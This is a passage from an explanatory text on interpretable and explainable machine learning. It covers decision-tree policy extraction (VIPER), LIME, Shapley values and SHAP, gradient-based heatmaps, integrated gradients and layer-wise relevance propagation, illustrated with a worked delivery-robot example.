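w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows the network's policy afterwards. V(s) is the same quantity for the action that the network would choose. The weight is therefore what the agent would lose through the worst possible action. In the video game Pong it is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when the ball is flying away.

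The robot example shows what the weights do. Suppose f is the difference in expected reward between the courtyard and the corridor, so a state's weight is the size of f, and all eight states are equally common. If the tree can test only for rain and battery level, it has to send urgent and routine parcels by the same route when it is raining and the battery is low. Taking the corridor is a mistake for urgent parcels, with a weight of 3, and taking the courtyard is a mistake for routine ones, with a weight of 1. Counting mistakes gives a tie, but VIPER weights them, so its tree takes the courtyard.

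The weights make trees much smaller. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while DAgger, an older algorithm that works similarly but without the weights, needed 7,967. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single question was enough.

Trees are also easier to check than networks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong and used a program to search for ways it could lose. The program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. After they added one question at the top of the tree, the program proved that the tree never loses. The original network didn't make this mistake, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it made others.

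In another survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) object that an extracted policy explains the approximation, not the original network. This doesn't matter if the hospital runs the tree, because the tree is then the procedure actually applied, and Rudin's objection no longer applies either. If the hospital runs the network and shows the nurse the tree, the tree is only a surrogate and will mislead the nurse wherever the two disagree.

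### Harder tasks and how to measure readability

VIPER was designed to make policies easy to verify, and many of its trees are too large to read. The tree for Pong has 385 leaves. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree reached 96% of the network's score but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through such deep trees themselves.

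Smaller trees perform worse on such tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their trees to 1,024 leaves. The trees scored 5,023 on half-cheetah against 8,898 for the network, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a simulated walking robot. Ringer and Tokic then removed branches that the agent rarely used, restoring them if the score fell too far. In a moon-landing game where 200 points count as success, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its average score fell only from 237 to 206. But scores varied a lot between landings, so a hospital or a factory would want to check the worst scores as well as the average.

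An average score can also hide a change in behaviour. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) extracted a shallow tree that balanced a pendulum as well as the network did. But the network adjusted its force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between extremes, which could wear out a real motor.

Frequent agreement with the network also doesn't guarantee a good score. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extracted two readable policies from one network for the moon-landing game. The decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the network's score. The logistic regression (a type of linear model) agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the network's score. This is a good reason to weight mistakes by how much they lower the score, as VIPER does.

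Researchers have no agreed measure of readability. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves and acknowledge that only studies with users could show whether this is the right measure. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as a plain program without loops or hidden operations, then measure the program's size and how long it takes to choose an action. Time corresponds to following one decision, and size to reading the whole policy. Trees do better than small networks on time, but a network can do better on size.

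None of these measures captures whether the questions mean anything. In two Atari games, the trees of Qian and colleagues score about as well as the networks, but their inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that another network computes from the screen. A reader can check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81 without learning anything about the game. The paper also shows its trees cut to a depth of three questions but reports scores for the full trees, so readers see a simpler policy than the one that was scored.

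A language model can also write the policy as a program. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a system in which a model proposes programs and uses images of their failures to improve them. On two standard control tasks, the results were comparable to those of PPO, a common algorithm for training networks. This approach may work better than extracting trees because a program isn't limited to yes-or-no questions about single inputs, but two tasks are too few to tell.

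### What the robot's rule leaves out

The robot's rule has named inputs, needs at most three questions and is never wrong about the route. But it doesn't show how close each decision was.

| Leaf of the tree | Route | Scores f of the states in it |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | courtyard | 1, 3, 3, 7 |
| Rain, battery fine | corridor | −3, −1 |
| Rain, low battery, routine parcel | corridor | −1 |
| Rain, low battery, urgent parcel | courtyard | 3 |

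In two of the rainy states the score is −1, so the robot only just stays indoors. If the developers raised its mild preference for the short way from 1 to 2.5, it would go out into the rain in both states, but would still stay indoors when the battery is fine and the parcel routine. Nobody could predict this from the rule, because it puts scores of −3 and −1 in the same leaf.

The scoring system from the start of this section does show the two close decisions, with the correct score of −1 for each. But it gives today's trip a score of 1 instead of 3, so a nurse would wrongly think the robot had almost stayed indoors.

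## Scoring the inputs from outside the model with LIME and Shapley values

If the hospital runs a network instead of a readable policy, its developers have to explain each trip afterwards. The simplest methods need no access to the network's weights. The developers feed the model inputs they choose, record the scores, and use them to calculate an attribution for each input. All these methods share the awkward step of deciding what to put in an input's place to "remove" it.

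### Resetting one input at a time

Occlusion means replacing one input with a neutral value and recording how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Zeiler and Fergus, introduced it for images. They slid a grey square across a photograph and watched the classifier's output to see whether the classifier was responding to the object or its surroundings.

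For the robot, the natural neutral value for each input is 0, meaning no rain, a full battery or a routine parcel. Today's score is 3. Without the rain, the score would be 7, so rain gets −4. With a full battery, the score would be −1, so the low battery gets 4. The urgent parcel also gets 4, by the same calculation.

These numbers add up to 4, but the score rose by only 2, from 1 when every input is 0 to 3 today. The difference comes from the term 2BU, which occlusion counts twice because resetting either the battery or the parcel removes the whole term. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes occlusion as an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values explained below, as long as the inputs are independent. This can't be right in general, because occlusion would count the term twice even if the robot's inputs were independent.

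Occlusion can also miss inputs altogether. Suppose a model raises an alarm when either of two sensors detects smoke, and both have. Resetting either sensor alone doesn't change the model's score, so both get an occlusion value of 0. Still, an occlusion value measures exactly how much the score would have changed if only that input had been reset.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes several inputs at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and yet behave simply near one case. The method has four steps:

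1. Describe the case in terms a person understands, such as which words an email contains or which patches make up an image.
2. Create many variants by removing random selections of these parts, and ask the model for its output on each.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the attributions.

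Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the model being explained, x is the case and z runs over the variants. L is the sum of g's squared errors, each weighted by the closeness π. D is a distance, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to rule out explanations that use more than K inputs, with K chosen to suit the reader.

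The robot has only eight states, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best linear model is

g = 0.5 − 4R + 3B + 3U.

The linear model gives the right route in every state, but its score is always off by exactly 0.5 (2.5 today instead of 3). It can't include the term 2BU, so the fit spreads that term's effect over the battery and parcel weights and the constant.

LIME's coefficients depend on how heavily it weights states close to today's. Let D² be the number of inputs that differ from today's. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 1.3 for the robot. With this width in the formula above, the battery and the parcel each get a coefficient of 3.29. As the width shrinks towards 0, both coefficients approach 4 and the fit becomes −1 − 4R + 4B + 4U, with the same coefficients as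 occlusion gives. This fit is exactly right today and in every state one change away, but on a dry day with a full battery and a routine parcel it gives −1 instead of 1, which predicts the wrong route.

Developers can't determine which width is correct because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out, the true local importance of each input is unknown for a real model. The widths they choose vary greatly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, used a width of 0.1 and 200 variants per case.

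### How far LIME's answers can be relied on

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on interpretable models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each model had used. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

LIME also revealed a "Clever Hans" classifier, one that gets correct answers by relying on irrelevant cues. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy in testing, but LIME's attributions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

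In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students looked at the same ten pictures both times and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

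The paper is less convincing on random variation. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant variants get little weight. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists instability among LIME's main weaknesses, since small changes in the sampling can change the explanation significantly. For example, the fit for the robot would give the battery 4 if the parcel happened to be urgent in every sampled variant, but 2 if it happened to be routine in all of them.

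Developers can check for this easily. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains the same case ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) and measures how much the coefficients vary and how well the linear model fits the variants. Both checks seem worth making every time, because a poor fit means that the model being explained isn't simple near this case and the coefficients describe very little of its behavior.

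LIME cannot explain some behaviour, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can explain that classification, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earn together. Applying it to a model means treating the inputs as the players and the change in score from a baseline as the earnings. Switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time shows how much each one changes the score. These changes can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

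For the robot, the baseline is again all zeros, and the three inputs can be switched on in six orders. Switching on the rain always changes the score by −4. Switching on the low battery adds 2 in the three orders where the parcel is still routine and 4 in the three where it is already urgent, so the battery's average is 3. The parcel's average is also 3. The three values add up to 2, the actual change in score from 1 to 3.

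The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the number of inputs. The value v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

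- The attributions add up to the whole change in score.
- Two inputs that always have the same effect get the same number.
- An input that never changes the score gets 0.
- If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Occlusion lacks the first property. Because of the second, the battery and the parcel each get half of 2BU. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the policy supports it or any other split, since the term needs both inputs.

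Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that LIME and several other methods all explain a decision with a linear model whose variables mark each input as present or absent. Shapley values are the only attributions in that family that match the model's output exactly, give 0 to absent inputs, and never decrease for an input when the model comes to depend on it more.

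They also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, a sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, Shapley values give each symptom 1, whereas occlusion would give each −3. SHAP's values were closer to the most common answer among 30 people than those of LIME or a third method. This is some evidence that people find SHAP's way of dividing credit natural, though it doesn't show that they would understand a list of SHAP values for a model they had never seen.

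Shapley values are easy to misread. Charging the battery would lower today's score by 4, as occlusion correctly shows, or by 2 if the parcel were routine, but not by the battery's Shapley value of 3. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In their plot of many patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so a doctor would naturally think that the model predicts a higher risk of heart disease for older patients. But when they changed only the age of one patient in the plot, the predicted risk fell, because the SHAP values of other inputs can change with age too. Such a plot reliably shows how the prediction changes only if the model is at least approximately additive near the case in question.

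### Computing Shapley values for large models

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of present and absent inputs, or 2ⁿ scores for n inputs. That is 8 scores for the robot's three inputs, about a million for a model with 20 inputs, and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for one with 87.

One solution is to average over a random sample of orders. The estimate is right on average, and quadrupling the sample halves the typical error. For the robot's battery, each order gives either 2 or 4, so an average over 100 random orders would typically differ from the true value of 3 by about 0.1.

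Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets similar accuracy from fewer queries. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but replaces the closeness weight with

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where k is the number of present inputs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when all inputs are present or all are absent, so the fit has to be exact in those two cases. With these weights and every combination included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the robot the result is 1 − 4R + 3B + 3U. The equally weighted fit also gave −4, 3 and 3, but only because the robot's inputs interact in pairs at most. If a term needed all three inputs, Shapley values would give each a third of it and the equally weighted fit a quarter.

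TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models that add up many decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the program goes down each tree once, tracking what share of all the combinations would reach each leaf, so it never has to list them. Because of Shapley's fourth property, it can then add up the results for the separate trees. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the work grows with T·L·D² instead of T·L·n·2ⁿ, for T trees with L leaves and depth D.

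*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's fraud detector that has 250 trees of depth 6 and 87 inputs, and must process each card payment within 200 milliseconds. Each tree has at most 64 leaves, so the formulas give roughly 600,000 steps for TreeSHAP and 2 × 10³² for the direct calculation. Based on typical running times, Mestre and colleagues expect TreeSHAP to take under 50 milliseconds and LIME about 80. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes FastSHAP, which can be used for other models and trains a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. This is fast, but the second network is also a black box.

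### Choosing the baseline

Shapley values explain the difference between the actual case and the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different explanation of the same decision.

| Baseline | Its score | Rain | Low battery | Urgent parcel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, battery full, parcel routine | 1 | −4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rainy, battery full, parcel routine | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average over all eight states | 1.5 | −2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

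With a rainy baseline, the explanation omits rain because it is the same in both cases. That answer is correct for a nurse who wants to know why the robot went out today when it stayed indoors on another rainy day, but useless to one who wants to know whether the robot noticed the rain. The baseline therefore serves as Miller's foil, the unstated alternative in a "why" question, and developers should choose a baseline that fits the question.

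This freedom, which American lenders also have when they choose which reasons to give for a refusal, can be abused. A company can keep an input out of its explanations by choosing a baseline that has the same value for that input as the applicant.

### Inputs that go together

SHAP software usually replaces missing inputs with values from real cases. Interventional sampling draws these values without regard to the inputs that are present, while conditional sampling draws only values that fit with those inputs. The two methods are equivalent when the inputs are independent.

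Suppose the robot charges from solar panels, so that its battery is low exactly when it rains. Half of all trips are rainy, and half of the parcels are urgent whatever the weather. The average score is 1.5. Interventional sampling gives rain −2, the battery 1.75 and the parcel 1.75, as in the last row of the table. Conditional sampling gives −0.17, −0.17 and 1.83. The battery's Shapley value is negative under conditional sampling, although the policy only adds points for a low battery, because a low battery implies rain and the expected score then falls from 1.5 to 1.

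Conditional values therefore describe what an input reveals about the score, while interventional values describe how the policy uses it. Conditional sampling can even give a nonzero value to an input that the model ignores, if that input is correlated with one it uses. Race, for example, could get a nonzero value in a model that predicts re-arrest without using race. Interventional sampling, however, can require the robot's score in rain with a full battery, a combination that never happens, and a network's output there may be meaningless because the network never trained on such cases. Popoola and Sheppard note that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP to hide discrimination, and Sarpong and Commey trace this to the same unrealistic queries.

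Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent inputs to simplify the calculation. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional ones because interventional sampling can produce implausibly large attributions for correlated inputs. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, say that the conditional version "has become standard". But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice "not a settled matter" and reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default.

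Interventional values seem the better default for explaining an agent's decision, because the question is what the policy did with its inputs. Conditional values are also harder to compute, since they require an estimate of how the missing inputs depend on the present ones for every combination. Olsen and Christensen make these estimates with TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, but they tested only models with few inputs so that they could go through every combination.

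### What to report with an attribution

A list of attributions means little unless the reader knows how the developers made these choices. In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things to report. For the robot's first set of Shapley values, a completed checklist could look like this:

| What to report | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The routing policy; the score f, not the route |
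| Inputs and display | Rain, low battery, urgent parcel; signed numbers |
| Baseline | All inputs 0 |
| Meaning of a missing input | Replaced by its baseline value, whatever the others are |
| Combinations used | All eight |
| Guaranteed properties | Shapley's four |
| Approximation and random seed | None; the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Different weights in the policy give different attributions |
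| Faithfulness and stability | The sum matches the change in score; the battery's value falls from 3 to 2 if the parcel is routine |
| Known weaknesses | The battery and the parcel interact, and their equal shares are a convention |

Even the first entry affects the result. If the developers explained the route, counting the courtyard as 1 and the corridor as 0, the Shapley values would be −0.67 for rain and 0.33 each for the battery and the parcel. They would add up to 0 because the robot takes the courtyard in both the actual state and the baseline state.

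For LIME, the entries on missing inputs and approximation would have to include the width, the number of variants and the seed. Sarpong and Commey fill in the list for a credit model in one paragraph, including a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so completing it takes little work. Without these entries, nobody can tell whether two explanations differ because of the models or the settings.

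The checklist is for researchers and would be of little use to a nurse. Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" that tell users in plain words which conclusions they may draw. Their card for SHAP shows the largest and smallest effect that changing a single input has on the prediction across the 50 cases most similar to the one being explained. If the two are far apart, the user knows not to read the attribution as an effect. On the robot's card, the battery's attribution of 3 would come with a note that a low battery adds 4 points when the parcel is urgent and 2 when it is routine.

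## Tracing a decision through the network with gradients and relevance propagation

LIME and Shapley values need many runs of the model, which takes a lot of computation when the inputs are pixels. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so switching them on one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs. Developers with access to the network's weights can get an attribution for every pixel with far less computation by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. They usually display the result as a heatmap, an image whose colours show how much each pixel counted for or against the decision.

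### The gradient

The simplest of these methods uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the output would rise or fall if a given input increased slightly. Training software already calculates gradients to adjust the weights. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and one backward pass give the gradient for every input.

The robot's formula becomes a small neural network if ReLU(B + U − 1) replaces the term BU. ReLU is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, so this unit outputs 1 if the battery is low and the parcel is urgent, and 0 otherwise. The network

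f = 1 − 4R + 2B + 2U + 2 · ReLU(B + U − 1)

gives the same score as before in all eight states. Today's slopes are −4 for rain and 4 each for the battery and the parcel. Half of each 4 comes directly from the input's own weight and half comes through the ReLU unit.

Samek and Müller point out that a gradient explains how the prediction would change rather than the prediction itself. On a dry day with a low battery and an urgent parcel, the slope for rain would still be −4, even though there would be no rain to count against the courtyard. Multiplying each slope by the value of its input solves this by giving rain 0 on dry days. Today all three inputs are 1, so gradient times input gives −4, 4 and 4.

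For images, the multiplication hides any pixel whose value is 0. If 0 stands for black, the heatmap will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly detects it, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad*.

Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

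### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient heatmaps of photographs look speckled, with scattered bright pixels that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by amounts too small to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even though the network's classification stayed correct. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image:

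M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise),

where M is the gradient heatmap and n is the number of copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad therefore costs up to about 50 times as much as a plain gradient.

The researchers judged the results by eye on 200 images, since nobody knew which pixels the network had used. They accept that the speckles might faithfully show that the network relies on scattered pixels. If so, SmoothGrad makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

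Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), avoids speckles by stopping before it reaches the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map showing where its pattern occurs. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the slope of the score for the chosen class, such as "cat", with respect to every position in the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
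2. Average the slopes within each feature map Aₖ to get its weight αₖ.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to 0, so that the heatmap is ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).

This takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass. But the heatmap had just 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, so it could show that the network used the cat but was too coarse to show whether it used the stripes. Step 3 also deletes all negative evidence, which for the robot would be the rain.

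Selvaraju and colleagues also used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. This failed on 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient heatmaps from the same network. Such tests are weak evidence of faithfulness because, as Samek and Müller observe, a faithful heatmap should miss the object if the classifier relies on the background.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by measuring the slopes all the way from a baseline to the actual input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of input i is

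IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope along a straight line from x′ to x. Developers approximate it with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

With a baseline of all zeros, the robot's three inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for rain is −4 throughout. The slope for the battery is 2 until the inputs reach 0.5, because B + U is still below 1 and the ReLU unit outputs 0. After that it is 4, so the battery's attribution is the average, 3. The parcel's attribution is also 3. The three attributions add up to 2, which equals the change in score from 1 to 3. This property, called completeness, holds for every network that has a slope at almost every point.

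Integrated gradients also have a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which means two networks with the same output for every input always get the same attributions. Any other path from the baseline to the input would preserve both properties, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable input features equally.

For the robot, integrated gradients match the Shapley values for the same baseline, but the two methods can disagree in other cases. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the inputs, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

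### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself instead of measuring slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and passes it back to the units that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. Unit j passes unit i in the layer below the amount

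Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the output of unit i times the weight connecting i to j, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all i plus unit j's bias, a constant learned in training. Each unit adds up the relevance it receives from all the units above it and passes the total on in the same way.

For the robot, this takes two steps:

1. The score of 3 is the sum of −4 from rain, 2 from the battery, 2 from the parcel, 2 from the ReLU unit and the constant 1. Each gets its own contribution as relevance.
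2. Inside the ReLU unit, the battery and the parcel contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, which makes 1. The unit has a relevance of 2, so the battery and the parcel get another 2 each and the bias gets −2.

The battery and the parcel therefore get 4 each, rain gets −4, and the two constants together get 1 − 2 = −1. These add up to the full score of 3. The total relevance stays the same in every layer, provided that the biases count as inputs, and Bach and colleagues call this property conservation.

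Many rules satisfy conservation, so it doesn't determine the relevance scores. Bach and colleagues give a second rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, which prevents relevance from becoming extremely large when zⱼ is close to 0. One version passes relevance only through positive contributions. It also conserves the score of 3, but gives rain a relevance of 0.

| Method | Rain | Low battery | Urgent parcel | Constants | Total | Cost |
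|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −4 | 4 | 4 | none | 4 | one forward and one backward pass |
| LRP, basic rule | −4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | one forward and one backward pass |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0 | 9/7 | 9/7 | 3/7 | 3 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from all zeros | −4 | 3 | 3 | none | 2 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients differ only in how they treat the threshold in the ReLU unit, which responds when B + U exceeds 1. Today the unit is past its threshold, so gradient times input credits both inputs with the unit's full slope. Their credit totals 4, although the unit adds only 2 to the score. Basic LRP gives the inputs the same credit but records the excess as −2 on the unit's bias. Integrated gradients also average in the part of the line where the unit was off, so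 each input gets 1.

The figure of 4 also depends on a detail of the network that never affects the robot. The formula would work just as well with ReLU(10B + 10U − 19), which also gives 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Gradient times input and basic LRP would then both give the battery and the parcel 22 each, and LRP would leave −37 on the constants. Integrated gradients would still give 3 and 3. The two networks' outputs differ only for fractional inputs, such as a battery reading of 0.97, which the robot never receives. Integrated gradients therefore seem the safer choice for yes-or-no inputs like these.

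### Right for the wrong reason

LRP's best-known success was exposing the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises many small patches of an image and applies a linear classifier to the summary. Samek and Müller describe it as the winning method of the PASCAL VOC competition.

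The Fisher vector classifier ranked horse pictures above others almost as well as the neural network did, as measured by average precision (80.5% against 81.6%), so the test scores gave no reason to suspect it. But the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the researchers believe nobody had noticed it in years of using the benchmark.

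Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the tag made the difference. When they removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmap, but the heatmap showed them what to edit. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

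People can't inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so the team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and use these links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
4. Use a mathematical measure of how clearly the clusters separate to pick out the interesting ones, and show them to a person.

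For the horse pictures, SpRAy produced the four strategies described earlier, two of which relied on the tag.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded other pictures by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. A few reasonable heatmaps are therefore poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

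Medical models have similar faults. Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of LRP to find the printed text on the COVID-19 scans. SpRAy probably works best for shortcuts like tags and printed text, which appear in similar places in many images. A shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's typical brightness, would be much harder to spot in a heatmap.

### Adapting LRP to transformers

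Language models and many newer image models are transformers. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and combines information across them through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network calculates how much weight to give the others and takes a weighted average of their values.

According to Sarpong and Commey, these attention weights don't reliably show what a prediction depends on, because researchers have shown that different weights can produce nearly identical predictions. The weights also leave out the rest of the network.

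LRP's original rule assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't suit attention, whose weights depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation layers (which rescale a layer's values) as the main causes of unreliable explanations. It treated the attention weights as constants, so that no relevance passes through them. Early software also passed no relevance through the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

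Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added two rules so that relevance could also pass through the attention weights. When the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, each gets half the relevance. The other rule covers softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. A score xᵢ that produces the weight sᵢ gets the relevance

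xᵢ · (rᵢ − sᵢ · Σ rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the relevance that has arrived at weight j. Softmax gives every token an equal weight even if all the scores are 0, and no input is responsible for that default. The rule therefore leaves some relevance on a hidden constant, as the robot's ReLU unit did. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than other methods on several language and image models, at about the cost of a single backward pass.

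Researchers have since extended LRP further. *Revisiting LRP* adds rules for the numbers that mark each token's place in the text (positional encodings), which earlier versions ignored. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that training software records, so that the method works on different network designs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model that processes both images and text is running, to reduce its false statements.

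The rule for multiplication means that LRP lacks implementation invariance, so it can assign different relevances in networks that compute the same result, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Similarly, if the robot's network multiplied B by U directly instead of using the ReLU unit, the battery and the parcel would get 3 each instead of 4, although every score would stay the same.

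You et al. also compared LRP scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from the input to BERT, a language model. The older method, which treats attention weights as constants, matched these effects more closely than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or add many tokens in order of relevance. Neither result shows which method is more faithful, since removing one input at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other, like the two smoke sensors.

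In the most realistic test so far, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate why language models fail. They looked for the first wrong token in a model's output and a replacement that would have led to a correct output. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' scores, which makes the explanation contrastive.

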